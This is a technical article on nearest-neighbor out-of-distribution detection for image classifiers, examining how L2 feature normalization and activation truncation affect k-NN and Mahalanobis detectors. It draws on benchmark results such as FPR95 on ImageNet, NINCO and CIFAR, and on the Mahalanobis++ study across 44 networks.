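# Feature normalization and activation truncation in nearest-neighbor out-of-distribution detection

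## How a nearest-neighbor detector scores an input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution (ID). A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The surrounding system can then abstain or ask a person to look. A nearest-neighbor detector scores an input by how far its internal representation in a neural network lies from those of the training examples, and flags the input if that distance is large. Its accuracy depends heavily on rescaling every representation to unit length and cutting off unusually large values before measuring distance.

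A ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K may be given an image that fits none of them, such as a close-up of cracked plaster. The network reduces the image to a feature vector of 2,048 numbers, which are the activations of its last hidden (penultimate) layer. A final linear layer turns this vector into 1,000 class scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probabilities always sum to one, so the network has to assign the plaster to some category, perhaps "stone wall".

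The simplest remedy is to distrust the classifier's prediction when its largest probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced this rule, now a standard baseline called maximum softmax probability (MSP). It can fail because networks often make overconfident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, as Sun explains in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023). The energy score is computed from the logits without converting them to probabilities. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, and higher values suggest ID. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.) In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), an ID image and a photograph of a house number receive softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores are 11.19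 and 7.11.

Other detectors look one layer earlier, at the feature vector itself. The Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector h to the mean μ of a class is

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ is the estimated covariance of the features, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. The detector takes the distance to the closest class. This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds share one shape. The score is also sensitive to the length of the feature vectors, a weakness that *Mahalanobis++* (2025) sets out to repair. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on the features of each class and found that they failed it. Their alternative assumes no particular shape.

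### The algorithm

The procedure of Sun and colleagues needs a trained network and its training images.

1. Run every training image x through the network and extract its feature vector φ(x).
2. Divide each vector by its L2 norm (the square root of its summed squares), which gives z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖₂, and store the results. The stored vectors are the reference set. This happens once, after training.
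3. When a test image arrives, extract and rescale its feature vector in the same way. Call it z*.
4. Compute the Euclidean distance from z* to every vector in the reference set and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
5. Take the k-th distance in the sorted list. This is the k-NN distance, r_k(z*).
6. Accept the image as ID if r_k(z*) is at or below a cutoff, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

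Class labels play no part in the search. A test image may have neighbors from a dozen classes, and only the k-th distance matters.

The cutoff is set from ID data alone, so it doesn't require guessing what the outliers will look like. It is usually the value that accepts 95% of ID images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes one way to set it, which is to compute the k-NN distance of each vector in the reference set and take a percentile of these distances, such as the 95th. A cutoff set on the training images may be too strict, though, because their features can cluster more tightly than those of new images from the same source. Using held-out ID images avoids this problem.

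Papers define the "k-NN score" differently. *Catalyst* (2026) averages the k smallest distances instead of taking the k-th, and its formula has no rescaling step, which is an important difference. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) also averages, and tests a variant that searches only the class the network predicted. Sun and colleagues compared averaging with taking the k-th distance and found that the two performed about equally well.

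Why should distance reveal an outlier at all? If the k-th neighbor is close, then k training vectors sit within a small region around z*, and the density of ID data there must be high. With n vectors in the reference set and m numbers in each, the density estimate is

k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1)),

where c is a constant and the exponent is m − 1 because vectors of unit length lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k matches the best possible decision under this estimate, provided that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is low. The proof says little about real networks. The error in the density estimate shrinks at a rate that includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), and for k = 1,000, a million training images and 2,048 dimensions that term is about 0.997. No realistic amount of data would bring it near zero. The case for the method therefore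 rests on experiments.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Most of those experiments use the same two measures. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more ID-like than a random OOD input.

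Suppose nineteen ID images have k-NN distances of 0.41, 0.42 and so on up to 0.59, and a twentieth has a distance of 0.80. Ten OOD images have distances of 0.455, 0.505, 0.555, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. A cutoff of 0.59 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images, which is 95%. It also accepts three of the ten OOD images, so FPR95 is 30%. AUROC is the share of all ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image has the smaller distance. This is true of 167 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 83.5%.

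A detector that scored images at random would accept OOD images as often as ID images, so its FPR95 would be 95% and its AUROC 50%. An FPR95 above 95% is worse than random scoring, because the detector accepts OOD images more often than ID images. In the example, FPR95 would be 100% if all ten OOD images had distances below 0.41.

With an ImageNet ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 97.0% to 98.5% for the Mahalanobis distance on three of their four test sets, which is worse than the 95% expected by chance. On one of the three, its AUROC was 52.65%, slightly better than chance. FPR95 can be worse than chance while AUROC is better because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC covers all thresholds.

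### The test images

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the four test sets that became standard for ImageNet classifiers, choosing categories they judged absent from ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, later searched 400 random images from each of the common test sets except SUN for objects that belong to an ImageNet class. They then built their own set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), and inspected every image in it.

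| Test set | What it contains | Images | Share with an ImageNet object |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 kinds of plant | 10,000 | 2.5% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | not counted |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of surface pattern | 5,640 | 25.6% |
| NINCO | 64 classes, including animal species and foods | 5,879 | none, by design |

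The contamination has mundane causes. Places includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. The striped images in Textures often show zebras.

The ImageNet objects in these OOD test sets also change what counts as a good FPR95. A flawless detector would reject every true outlier in Places and accept about 95% of the images that contain an ImageNet object, so its FPR95 would be near 57%. For Textures, it would be about 24%. Yet Sun and colleagues report 10.9% on Textures for k-NN with an ordinary classifier. If a quarter of the images are ID, the detector must have rejected more than half of those. The low figure still shows that k-NN distance reacts strongly to textures, but it is low partly because the detector wrongly rejected images that are ID by the benchmark's own definition.

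NINCO avoids the problem and is harder. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark suite, lists it as "near-OOD", meaning that its images resemble the training categories more closely. The k-NN detector does much less well on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried it with 26 classifiers, and with 15 of them it did worse than the MSP baseline. For a ResNet-50, the FPR95 averaged over the 64 classes was 77.9%, against 72.4% for MSP. NINCO has not replaced the older sets, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses it alongside iNaturalist and Textures.

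### Choosing k and the size of the reference set

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and picked one for each training set using a validation procedure from earlier work. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes), 200 for CIFAR-100 (the same number of images in a hundred classes) and 1,000 for ImageNet. A value chosen for one dataset can't safely be reused on another. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) applied the algorithm to sound in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, using k = 5 for a set of spoken keywords and k = 100 for a set of human noises such as coughs and sneezes.

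If k is very small, a few odd training images can distort the score, while a very large k brings in training images that have little to do with the test image. The best k also depends on the size of the reference set, n, because the density estimate depends on the ratio k/n. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, about ten per class, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10.

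The smaller set was about as accurate as the full one. With an ordinary classifier, average FPR95 over the four customary test sets was 54.32% with 1% of the images and 54.68% with all of them. Scoring one image took 7.04 milliseconds with the small set, the same as the MSP baseline, and 10.31 with the full one. The small set reduces memory use more than it reduces scoring time. A million vectors of 2,048 numbers take up roughly 8 gigabytes at ordinary 32-bit precision, and *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* halves the memory per vector by storing 16-bit numbers.

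### Two ways of training the features

The detector depends on the features that training produces, and the experiments mostly use features from two kinds of training. Cross-entropy training, the ordinary way to train a classifier, raises the predicted probability of the correct class for each image. Apart from a constant, each class's logit is the inner product of the feature vector with that class's weight vector, so training can raise the probability by turning the feature vector toward the correct class's weights or by making it longer. The loss doesn't require images of one class to have features that are close together, as long as the final layer can separate them from the other classes.

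Supervised contrastive training (SupCon), proposed by Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), compares images with one another. A small extra network projects each feature vector to 128 numbers and rescales the result to unit length. The loss falls when an image's projection has a large inner product with those of other images of its class, relative to its inner products with everything else in the batch. After training, the extra network is discarded and a linear classifier is trained on the frozen features. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) identifies a major difference between the two losses, which is that SupCon is designed to gather samples of the same class. The losses also differ in a way that affects distances, because SupCon compares projections of unit length and so rewards agreement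 in direction only.

Compact classes ought to suit a detector that looks for close neighbors, and on the whole they do. Sun and colleagues report these FPR95 values for k-NN with the full reference set:

| Training | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.77% | 68.88% | 78.15% | 10.90% | 54.68% |
| SupCon | 30.18% | 48.99% | 59.15% | 15.55% | 38.47% |

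On Textures, cross-entropy does better than SupCon. The networks being compared also differ in more than their loss. The SupCon network classifies ImageNet more accurately (79.10% against 75.08%), and in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where SupCon again did better, it trained for 500 epochs against 100 for cross-entropy. Some of SupCon's gain may simply come from a better network.

### Two operations before the distance

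The first operation, L2 normalization, is already part of the algorithm above. It divides each feature vector by its norm, which discards the vector's length and keeps its direction. Sun and colleagues found that it lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points on the SupCon ImageNet network. The second operation, activation truncation (known as ReAct), replaces every activation above a cutoff c with c. Adding it to the same detector lowered average FPR95 further, from 38.47% to 26.45%.

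Truncation does not always help. With the energy score on a ResNet-50, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a mean FPR95 of 97.4% on NINCO with truncation and 77.9% without it. For the k-NN distance, Sun and colleagues report results for truncation only in combination with normalization. The two operations also overlap, since capping the largest activations shortens a feature vector and usually changes its direction. The results from Sun and colleagues therefore do not show how much of the improvement comes from comparing directions instead of positions and how much comes from removing the extreme activations that OOD inputs can cause.

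## What L2 normalization does to the nearest-neighbor distance

The Euclidean distance between two feature vectors depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them. L2 normalization removes the effect of length, which helps if the lengths were distorting the comparison and hurts if they carried useful information.

### Separating length from angle

Let u be the feature vector of a test image, v a vector in the reference set and θ the angle between them. The squared distance is

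‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ.

Subtracting 2‖u‖‖v‖ and adding it back gives

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ).

The first term depends only on the difference between the two norms and is zero when they are equal. The second term grows with both the angle and the product of the norms, so the same angle adds nine times as much to the squared distance between two vectors of norm 30 as between two vectors of norm 10.

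For vectors of unit length, the first term vanishes and the product of the norms is 1, which leaves

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos θ).

The distance between two normalized vectors rises steadily with the angle between them, from 0 at 0 degrees to 2 at 180 degrees, so sorting by distance gives the same order as sorting by angle. The activations in a ResNet-50's feature vectors are never negative, so no two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart and no distance exceeds √2, or about 1.41.

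*OODD* (2025) points out that a detector can then replace Euclidean distance with cosine similarity (cos θ) and make the same decisions by computing only a dot product. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes its k-NN detector as using the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, to the k-th neighbor. The description includes no separate normalization step, but the detector ranks images exactly as that of Sun and colleagues does.

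The equivalence holds for the k-th distance but not for an average over k neighbors. Suppose image A has two neighbors at cosine distances of 0 and 0.5, and image B has two neighbors both at 0.2. The average cosine distance is 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B, so A looks more like an outlier. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 0 and 1 for A, and 0.63 and 0.63 for B. These average 0.50 for A and 0.63 for B, so B looks more like an outlier.

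L2 normalization can change detection decisions only if feature vectors differ in norm. If they all had the same norm R, each raw distance would be R times the normalized one, so the decisions would be the same.

### An example in which the raw distance fails

Suppose the reference set holds two vectors that point in the same direction and have norms of 30 and 10. An ID test vector has norm 30 and lies at 25 degrees to them. An OOD test vector has norm 4 and lies at 60 degrees to them. The detector uses k = 1, so only the nearest reference vector counts.

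| Test vector | Raw distance to the vector of norm 30 | Raw distance to the vector of norm 10 | Raw k-NN distance | Normalized k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID (norm 30, 25°) | 13.0 | 21.4 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| OOD (norm 4, 60°) | 28.2 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1.00 |

By raw distance, the OOD vector is closer to its nearest neighbor than the ID vector is, and normalization corrects this. The ID vector's squared distance is 169, all from the angle. The OOD vector's is 76, with 36 from the difference in length and 40 from the angle. The OOD vector is more than twice as far from its neighbor in angle, but its angular term is less than a quarter as large because that term is proportional to the product of the two norms, which is 40 for the OOD vector and 900 for the ID vector.

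Even at 90 degrees, the largest angle possible in a ResNet-50, the OOD vector's distance would be 10.8, still less than 13.0. By the triangle inequality, the k-NN distance of a test vector is at most its own norm plus the k-th smallest norm in the reference set. With k = 1,000 and more than a million training images, the shortest 0.1% of the training features are enough to keep this limit low for every short test vector.

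The example depends on the reference vector of norm 10. Without it, the OOD vector's distance would be 28.2 and the raw distance would order the vectors correctly. So this failure requires both OOD vectors that are shorter than typical ID vectors and a few short ID vectors.

The density argument for the k-NN distance doesn't rule out this failure. The proof by Sun and colleagues, which also works for raw vectors with an exponent of m in place of m − 1, assumes that outliers are equally likely to fall anywhere the ID density is low. But outliers with short vectors all fall near the origin, where distances between vectors are small because the vectors are short, so the estimated density is high. Halving the length of every vector in a cloud halves the distances between them, which in 2,048 dimensions multiplies the density by 2²⁰⁴⁸.

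### The 61-point gain

Sun and colleagues computed the k-NN distance on their SupCon ImageNet network from both raw and normalized feature vectors, and found that normalization lowered FPR95 by 61.05 points. They report an FPR95 of 38.47% with normalization but only plot the result without it. Adding 61.05 to 38.47 gives about 99.5% for the raw features. This value is calculated here rather than published, but it would change little if 61.05% were a relative reduction, which would make the starting value 98.8%.

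The raw distance therefore did worse than chance. At a cutoff that accepted 95% of ID images, the detector would have flagged 5% of ID images as OOD but only about 0.5% of OOD images.

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the lengths of the feature vectors. ID images tend to have longer vectors than OOD images, as earlier studies also found, and distances between long vectors can be large. ID images can therefore have large k-NN distances, although the method needs them to be small. They support this explanation with three plots comparing ID and OOD images. The first shows that ID images have larger norms, the second that their raw k-NN distances are also large, and the third that normalization largely removes the problem.

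The plots are consistent with the explanation, and the decomposition above shows how vector length could produce this pattern. However, the plots show whole distributions, so they do not establish that the ID images with the longest vectors have the largest raw distances.

### Whether the SupCon network is typical

All the ablations in the paper use this one SupCon network, so the 61-point gain is a result for one architecture, one loss and one training set. Sun and colleagues say in their introduction that nearest-neighbor distance performs poorly on the features of a standard classifier, but they give no figure for cross-entropy features without normalization.

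SupCon may be an extreme case, because its loss ignores the length of the projections and so does little to directly constrain the length of the features they are computed from. Results for the Mahalanobis distance also suggest this. Across the 44 ImageNet classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*, normalization lowers that detector's FPR95 by 7.6 points on average, but on a SupCon ResNet-50 it lowers it by 51 points, from 95.5% to 44.5%. On a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, it raises FPR95 slightly, from 49.5% to 52.0%. The Mahalanobis distance also rescales the features by their covariance, so these figures do not carry over directly to k-NN, but they suggest that the gain for k-NN on other networks could be much smaller than 61 points.

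OOD vectors are not always shorter than in-distribution ones, either. *Mahalanobis++* plots feature norms for a range of networks, and natural OOD images, such as those in NINCO, often have longer vectors than ImageNet images. Synthetic noise images tend to have shorter ones.

Normalization can hurt detection when OOD vectors are longer than ID vectors. Suppose that an OOD vector in the example above had norm 45 and lay at 25 degrees to the reference vectors, the same angle as the ID vector. Its raw distance would be 21.9, against 13.0 for the ID vector, so the detector would rank the two correctly. After normalization both distances would be 0.43, and the detector could not tell the vectors apart. Normalization might therefore improve the detection of noise images and worsen the detection of unfamiliar animals on the same network.

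The k-NN results in *Mahalanobis++* do not show how often this happens, because they use normalized features. Measuring this directly would require running k-NN with and without normalization on the same large collection of networks.

### What normalization leaves to training

Removing the lengths does not ensure that the directions separate ID from OOD images. Sun and colleagues normalized the features in all their main experiments, but results still differed widely between training methods. On ImageNet, average FPR95 was 16 points lower with SupCon than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network (ResNet-18), average FPR95 over five test sets was 29.15% with cross-entropy and 11.07% with SupCon, which was better on all five.

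The ImageNet average for cross-entropy (54.68%) also flatters the detector. These are the FPR95 values of three scores on the same cross-entropy ResNet-50:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99% | 70.83% | 73.99% | 68.00% |
| Energy | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% |
| Normalized k-NN | 59.77% | 68.88% | 78.15% | 10.90% |

Normalized k-NN has the lowest average FPR95 of the three methods, but only because of Textures. On the other three datasets it averages 68.9%, compared with 60.0% for energy and 66.6% for MSP. The energy score would have been better for detecting unfamiliar plants and scenes, and it needs no reference set.

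Cross-entropy training does not always produce features this poor. Sun and colleagues tested a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, fine-tuned on ImageNet with cross-entropy. Its FPR95 with normalized k-NN was 7.30% on iNaturalist, 48.40% on SUN, 56.46% on Places and 39.91% on Textures. The average is 38.0%, about the same as for the SupCon ResNet-50. iNaturalist was by far the easiest set for the transformer, whereas Textures was the easiest for the cross-entropy ResNet-50.

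The performance of normalized k-NN varies widely across the 44 classifiers in *Mahalanobis++*. Its FPR95, averaged over five OOD test sets from the OpenOOD benchmark, ranges from 25.8% to 77.8%, with a mean of 48.9%. This average is lower for k-NN than for MSP on 35 of the 44 networks. On NINCO alone, however, the mean FPR95 is 61.5% for k-NN and 58.9% for MSP.

Architecture does not account for all of this spread. Six ViT-B/16 networks in the collection differ in how they were trained, and their FPR95 with normalized k-NN ranges from 35.6% to 65.5%. One of the six was trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization, and pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Its feature norms vary unusually little, so normalization can make little difference to its distances. Yet its FPR95 is higher with k-NN (54.3%) than with MSP (46.5%), so the weakness of k-NN on this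 network must come mainly from the directions of the features.

In *Mahalanobis++*, the SupCon ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet less accurately than the ordinary one (78.7% against 80.9%), but its FPR95 with normalized k-NN is lower (47.0% against 67.8%). Higher accuracy therefore cannot explain SupCon's advantage in this comparison, though the two networks may also differ in other parts of their training, such as data augmentation.

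Agreement in direction isn't sufficient even within SupCon. Sun and colleagues found that the 2,048-number feature vectors gave lower FPR95 on every test set than the 128-number projections computed from them, even though SupCon's loss acts on the projections. They suggest that the projection is too small to preserve all the useful information.

Results for sound show a similar dependence on the network. Bukhsh and Saeed used normalized features from audio classifiers trained without a contrastive loss. With human noises such as coughs as the ID data, average FPR95 was 43.94% with MobileNet and 16.71% with EfficientNet-B0. Even the MobileNet result was well below the 64.43% of MSP on the same network, so k-NN distances can evidently be useful without contrastive training. Bukhsh and Saeed did not test raw features, so it is unclear how much normalization contributed.

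### A detector that works better on raw distances

The clearest evidence that normalization is not always needed comes from driving scenes. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) presents a detector that locates unfamiliar objects in an image, such as animals on a road, by scoring each small region separately. It takes its features from a semantic segmentation network, which assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. A region's score is the average Euclidean distance to its three nearest neighbors among 100,000 reference features, without normalization.

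They compared this score with an energy score on four networks and two benchmarks, RoadAnomaly (photographs from the web) and StreetHazards (synthetic scenes). In this field, FPR95 usually refers instead to the share of normal pixels that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, and lower is still better.

| Network | RoadAnomaly, energy | RoadAnomaly, raw k-NN | StreetHazards, energy | StreetHazards, raw k-NN |
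|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.98% | 54.72% | 19.31% | 25.88% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 59.43% | 40.02% | 25.19% | 18.66% |
| MiT-B2 | 27.74% | 18.38% | 25.33% | 20.44% |
| ViT-S | 34.54% | 19.75% | 28.94% | 18.37% |

Raw k-NN had the lower FPR95 in seven of the eight comparisons, so raw distances can be informative. The exception was one of the two ResNet-50 tests.

Galesso and colleagues also compared distance functions on RoadAnomaly with a larger transformer (ViT-B). FPR95 was 8.26% with Euclidean distance, 8.32% with L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) and 13.93% with cosine similarity. Average precision, which summarizes how many of the flagged pixels are truly anomalous across all thresholds, was 85.83%, 85.29% and 80.71%, respectively. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity would have ranked the regions almost identically on unit-length features, so the gap between them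 reflects the lengths of the vectors, which improved detection here.

The kind of feature may explain why. For transformers, Galesso and colleagues used the last layer's "keys" rather than its output. Attention takes the dot product of these vectors with others, called queries, to determine how strongly one region of the image influences another. Galesso and colleagues tried cosine similarity because of this dot product. But a dot product depends on length as well as angle, so a longer key can change how much influence a region has. If the network uses key length in this way, normalization discards something the network learned. Galesso and colleagues did not test this explanation.

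The choice of feature mattered more than the choice of distance. On the ViT-B, replacing the keys with the output of the last layer lowered the average precision of raw k-NN from 85.4% to 71.6%, a larger drop than switching from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity caused.

This comparison of distance functions covers one network and one benchmark, and its features describe regions instead of whole images. It does not show that raw distances would work better for an ImageNet classifier, but it does refute the claim that k-NN detection works only on normalized features. Sun and colleagues call a "compact and normalized feature space" the key to the method's success, and the evidence for normalization is very strong for their SupCon network. Other networks have to be tested individually to establish whether they need it.

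Held-out ID images can give a first indication of whether normalization will matter. If their raw k-NN distances rise steadily with their feature norms, the detector is partly ranking images by norm, and ID images with long feature vectors risk being flagged as OOD. If the norms barely vary, normalization will matter little for ID images. Neither check shows whether future OOD images will have short or long feature vectors.

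### Different detectors under the name k-NN

Some published descriptions of the k-NN baseline omit normalization. *DAVIS* (2026) and *Catalyst* both define the score as the average Euclidean distance from a test feature to its k nearest training features, with no rescaling. The experiments may still have used normalized features, because a paper's formula can omit a step that the code performs. If the experiments used raw distances, their "KNN" results are for a different detector from the one that Sun and colleagues proposed.

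The pytorch-ood library includes a detector that, according to its documentation, implements the method of Sun and colleagues. In version 0.3.0, however, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn* contains no normalization step. The detector passes the features it receives to a standard nearest-neighbor search and returns the Euclidean distance to the closest one. This fixes k at 1, whereas Sun and colleagues chose 1,000 for the full ImageNet training set.

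Someone who runs this code on ordinary feature vectors will get raw distances, and on a network like the SupCon ResNet-50 the result could be worse than chance. A weak k-NN baseline in a comparison may therefore reflect a missing division by the norm rather than a weakness of the method. Users of pytorch-ood can fix this by normalizing the features before fitting the detector or by setting the search option for cosine distance. Either change restores the ranking by angle, although k remains 1.

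## Normalization in Mahalanobis and density-based detectors

Any detector that works on feature vectors can normalize them first, so testing other detectors can show whether normalization helps beyond k-NN. The broadest evidence comes from Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++*, which computes the Mahalanobis distance from both raw and normalized features on 44 ImageNet classifiers. The normalized version of the detector is also called Mahalanobis++.

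### Why Gaussian features should have similar norms

The Mahalanobis detector computes a separate mean for each class but a single covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of the class covariances weighted by class size. A separate matrix for each class would not be invertible, because there are 2,048 features and only about 1,300 training images per class. The detector therefore has to assume that all classes have the same covariance, in addition to assuming that each class is Gaussian.

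The first assumption has a consequence that is easy to check. If a feature vector h comes from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, its squared norm averages

tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖²,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the features. The variance of the squared norm is the sum, over all principal directions i, of

2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i and μᵢ is the component of the mean along it. When many directions have similar variances, their fluctuations largely cancel. Take 1,024 features that each have a variance of 1, and a mean whose squared length is 1,024. The squared norm then averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of about 78, so the norms cluster around 45 with a standard deviation below 1. If one direction held all the variance, the norms would spread much more widely.

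Real covariances lie between these extremes, so Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians that the detector had fitted to features from SwinV2-B. This transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and produces 1,024-dimensional features. The norms of the simulated vectors varied little around their averages. The norms of the training features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

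The raw Mahalanobis distance has an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO with SwinV2-B, which classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. With the augreg ViT-B/16, the FPR95 is only 31.3%, even though that network is less accurate (84.5%). The ViT's feature norms vary about as little as the Gaussian model predicts, but the two networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone does not show that the norms cause SwinV2-B's higher FPR95.

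### How short outliers pass as in-distribution

On SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors tend to get small Mahalanobis distances whether they are ID or OOD. To isolate the effect of length, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vector of every NINCO image by a factor α, which doesn't change its direction for α > 0, and left the ID vectors alone. Lengthening the OOD vectors made them easier to detect, and at α = 2 the FPR95 was zero. Shortening them made them harder to detect, and at about half their original length the detector accepted every OOD image as ID. It still did so at α = 0, where every OOD vector is the zero vector.

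A short calculation shows how this can happen. Over the training set, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector to its own class mean averages exactly d, the number of features. Suppose that an OOD vector scatters around a class mean in the same way. Multiplying it by α changes its average squared distance to that mean to

(1 − α)²M + α²d,

where M is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the class mean. If d = 1,024 and M = 512, the squared distance is 1,024 at the original length, 4,608 at double the length and 384 at half the length. Shrinking the vector moves it away from the mean in one direction, but it also shrinks the scatter in all the others, and the second effect is larger.

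This value of M is only illustrative. But since the detector accepted the zero vector, at least one SwinV2-B class mean must lie close enough to the origin for the mechanism to work. The raw k-NN distance has a similar weakness.

### What normalization changes in the fit

The normalized detector divides every training vector by its norm, estimates the class means and shared covariance from the normalized vectors, and normalizes each test vector before scoring it. Multiplying a test vector by a positive α therefore does not change its score. Unit-length vectors cannot be exactly Gaussian because they all lie on a sphere, but Gaussian vectors in high dimensions can have nearly constant norms.

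To check the fit, Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training vector, scaled the result to unit standard deviation and compared it with a normal distribution along three directions. They used quantile-quantile plots, which plot the sorted values of a sample against those expected from a given distribution, so that a match gives a straight diagonal line. For SwinV2-B and another transformer, DeiT3, the raw features had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, and normalization moved the curves closer to the diagonal. For the augreg ViT-B/16, the curves were close to the diagonal with or without normalization.

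*MahaVar* (2026) repeats the explanation that normalization helps by making each class more Gaussian. The plots do not quite establish this, because they pool all the classes. Pooling classes that are each perfectly Gaussian but have different variances would also produce heavy tails, so the plots cannot show whether the classes are non-Gaussian or just have unequal variances.

A variance-deviation score tests the second assumption separately. To compute it, one rescales the features by the shared covariance and draws random directions. The score is the squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance along a direction, averaged over directions and classes. A score of zero would mean all classes had the same covariance.

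| Network | Raw features | Normalized features |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Taking square roots, we find that normalization lowers the typical difference for SwinV2-B from about 51% to about 35%, partly because it removes the effect of vector length. If one class has vectors twice as long as another's but equally spread in direction, its variances are four times as large before normalization. The remaining 35% shows that SwinV2-B's classes still differ considerably in the spread of their directions. The score fell on ten of the eleven networks that Müller and Hein examined, all except augreg.

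Normalization also spreads the wrongly flagged ID images across more classes. At a cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images, the detector flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 classes with the raw distance and from 728 with the normalized distance. If every ID image had the same 5% chance of being flagged, with about 50 test images per class, the number would be above 900, so the errors are still concentrated in some classes.

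### Results on 44 classifiers

These are the average FPR95 values over the 44 networks. The near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far-OOD sets, which resemble ImageNet less, are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O.

| Detector | All five sets | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Normalized k-NN | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
| Raw Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
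| Normalized Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |

Normalization lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 on 41 of the 44 networks. The largest drop was 51 points, on the SupCon ResNet-50. Without that network, the average reduction would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. On SwinV2-L, a larger version of SwinV2-B, FPR95 fell from 41.8% to 24.7%. The average fell further on NINCO, from 53.8% to 42.9%. NINCO excludes ID images, so ID images hidden in the OOD sets do not explain the improvement.

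Smaller images give a similar picture. Across eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, average FPR95 fell from 52.5% to 44.1%, and normalized k-NN averaged 50.9%.

Normalization helps the relative Mahalanobis distance less. This variant takes the class distance and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Normalization lowered its average FPR95 on the 44 ImageNet networks from 41.8% to 38.9%. The subtraction may already cancel part of the effect of vector length, since a short vector can be unusually close to both Gaussians.

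#### The three networks that got worse

Two of the three exceptions are augreg vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With normalization, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on the base-size network and from 21.0% to 23.9% on the large one. Müller and Hein explain that these networks already satisfy the detector's assumptions: their feature norms vary little, their tails are light, and their norms don't correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. That explains why normalization didn't help, but not why it raised FPR95. Even small variations in the norm may carry useful information, which normalization removes.

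This good behavior depends partly on how the network is fine-tuned. The augreg2 network starts from the same pretrained weights as the base-size augreg network but is fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It classifies ImageNet slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but without normalization its Mahalanobis FPR95 is 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for augreg. Normalization closes only part of this gap, lowering augreg2's FPR95 to 38.2%.

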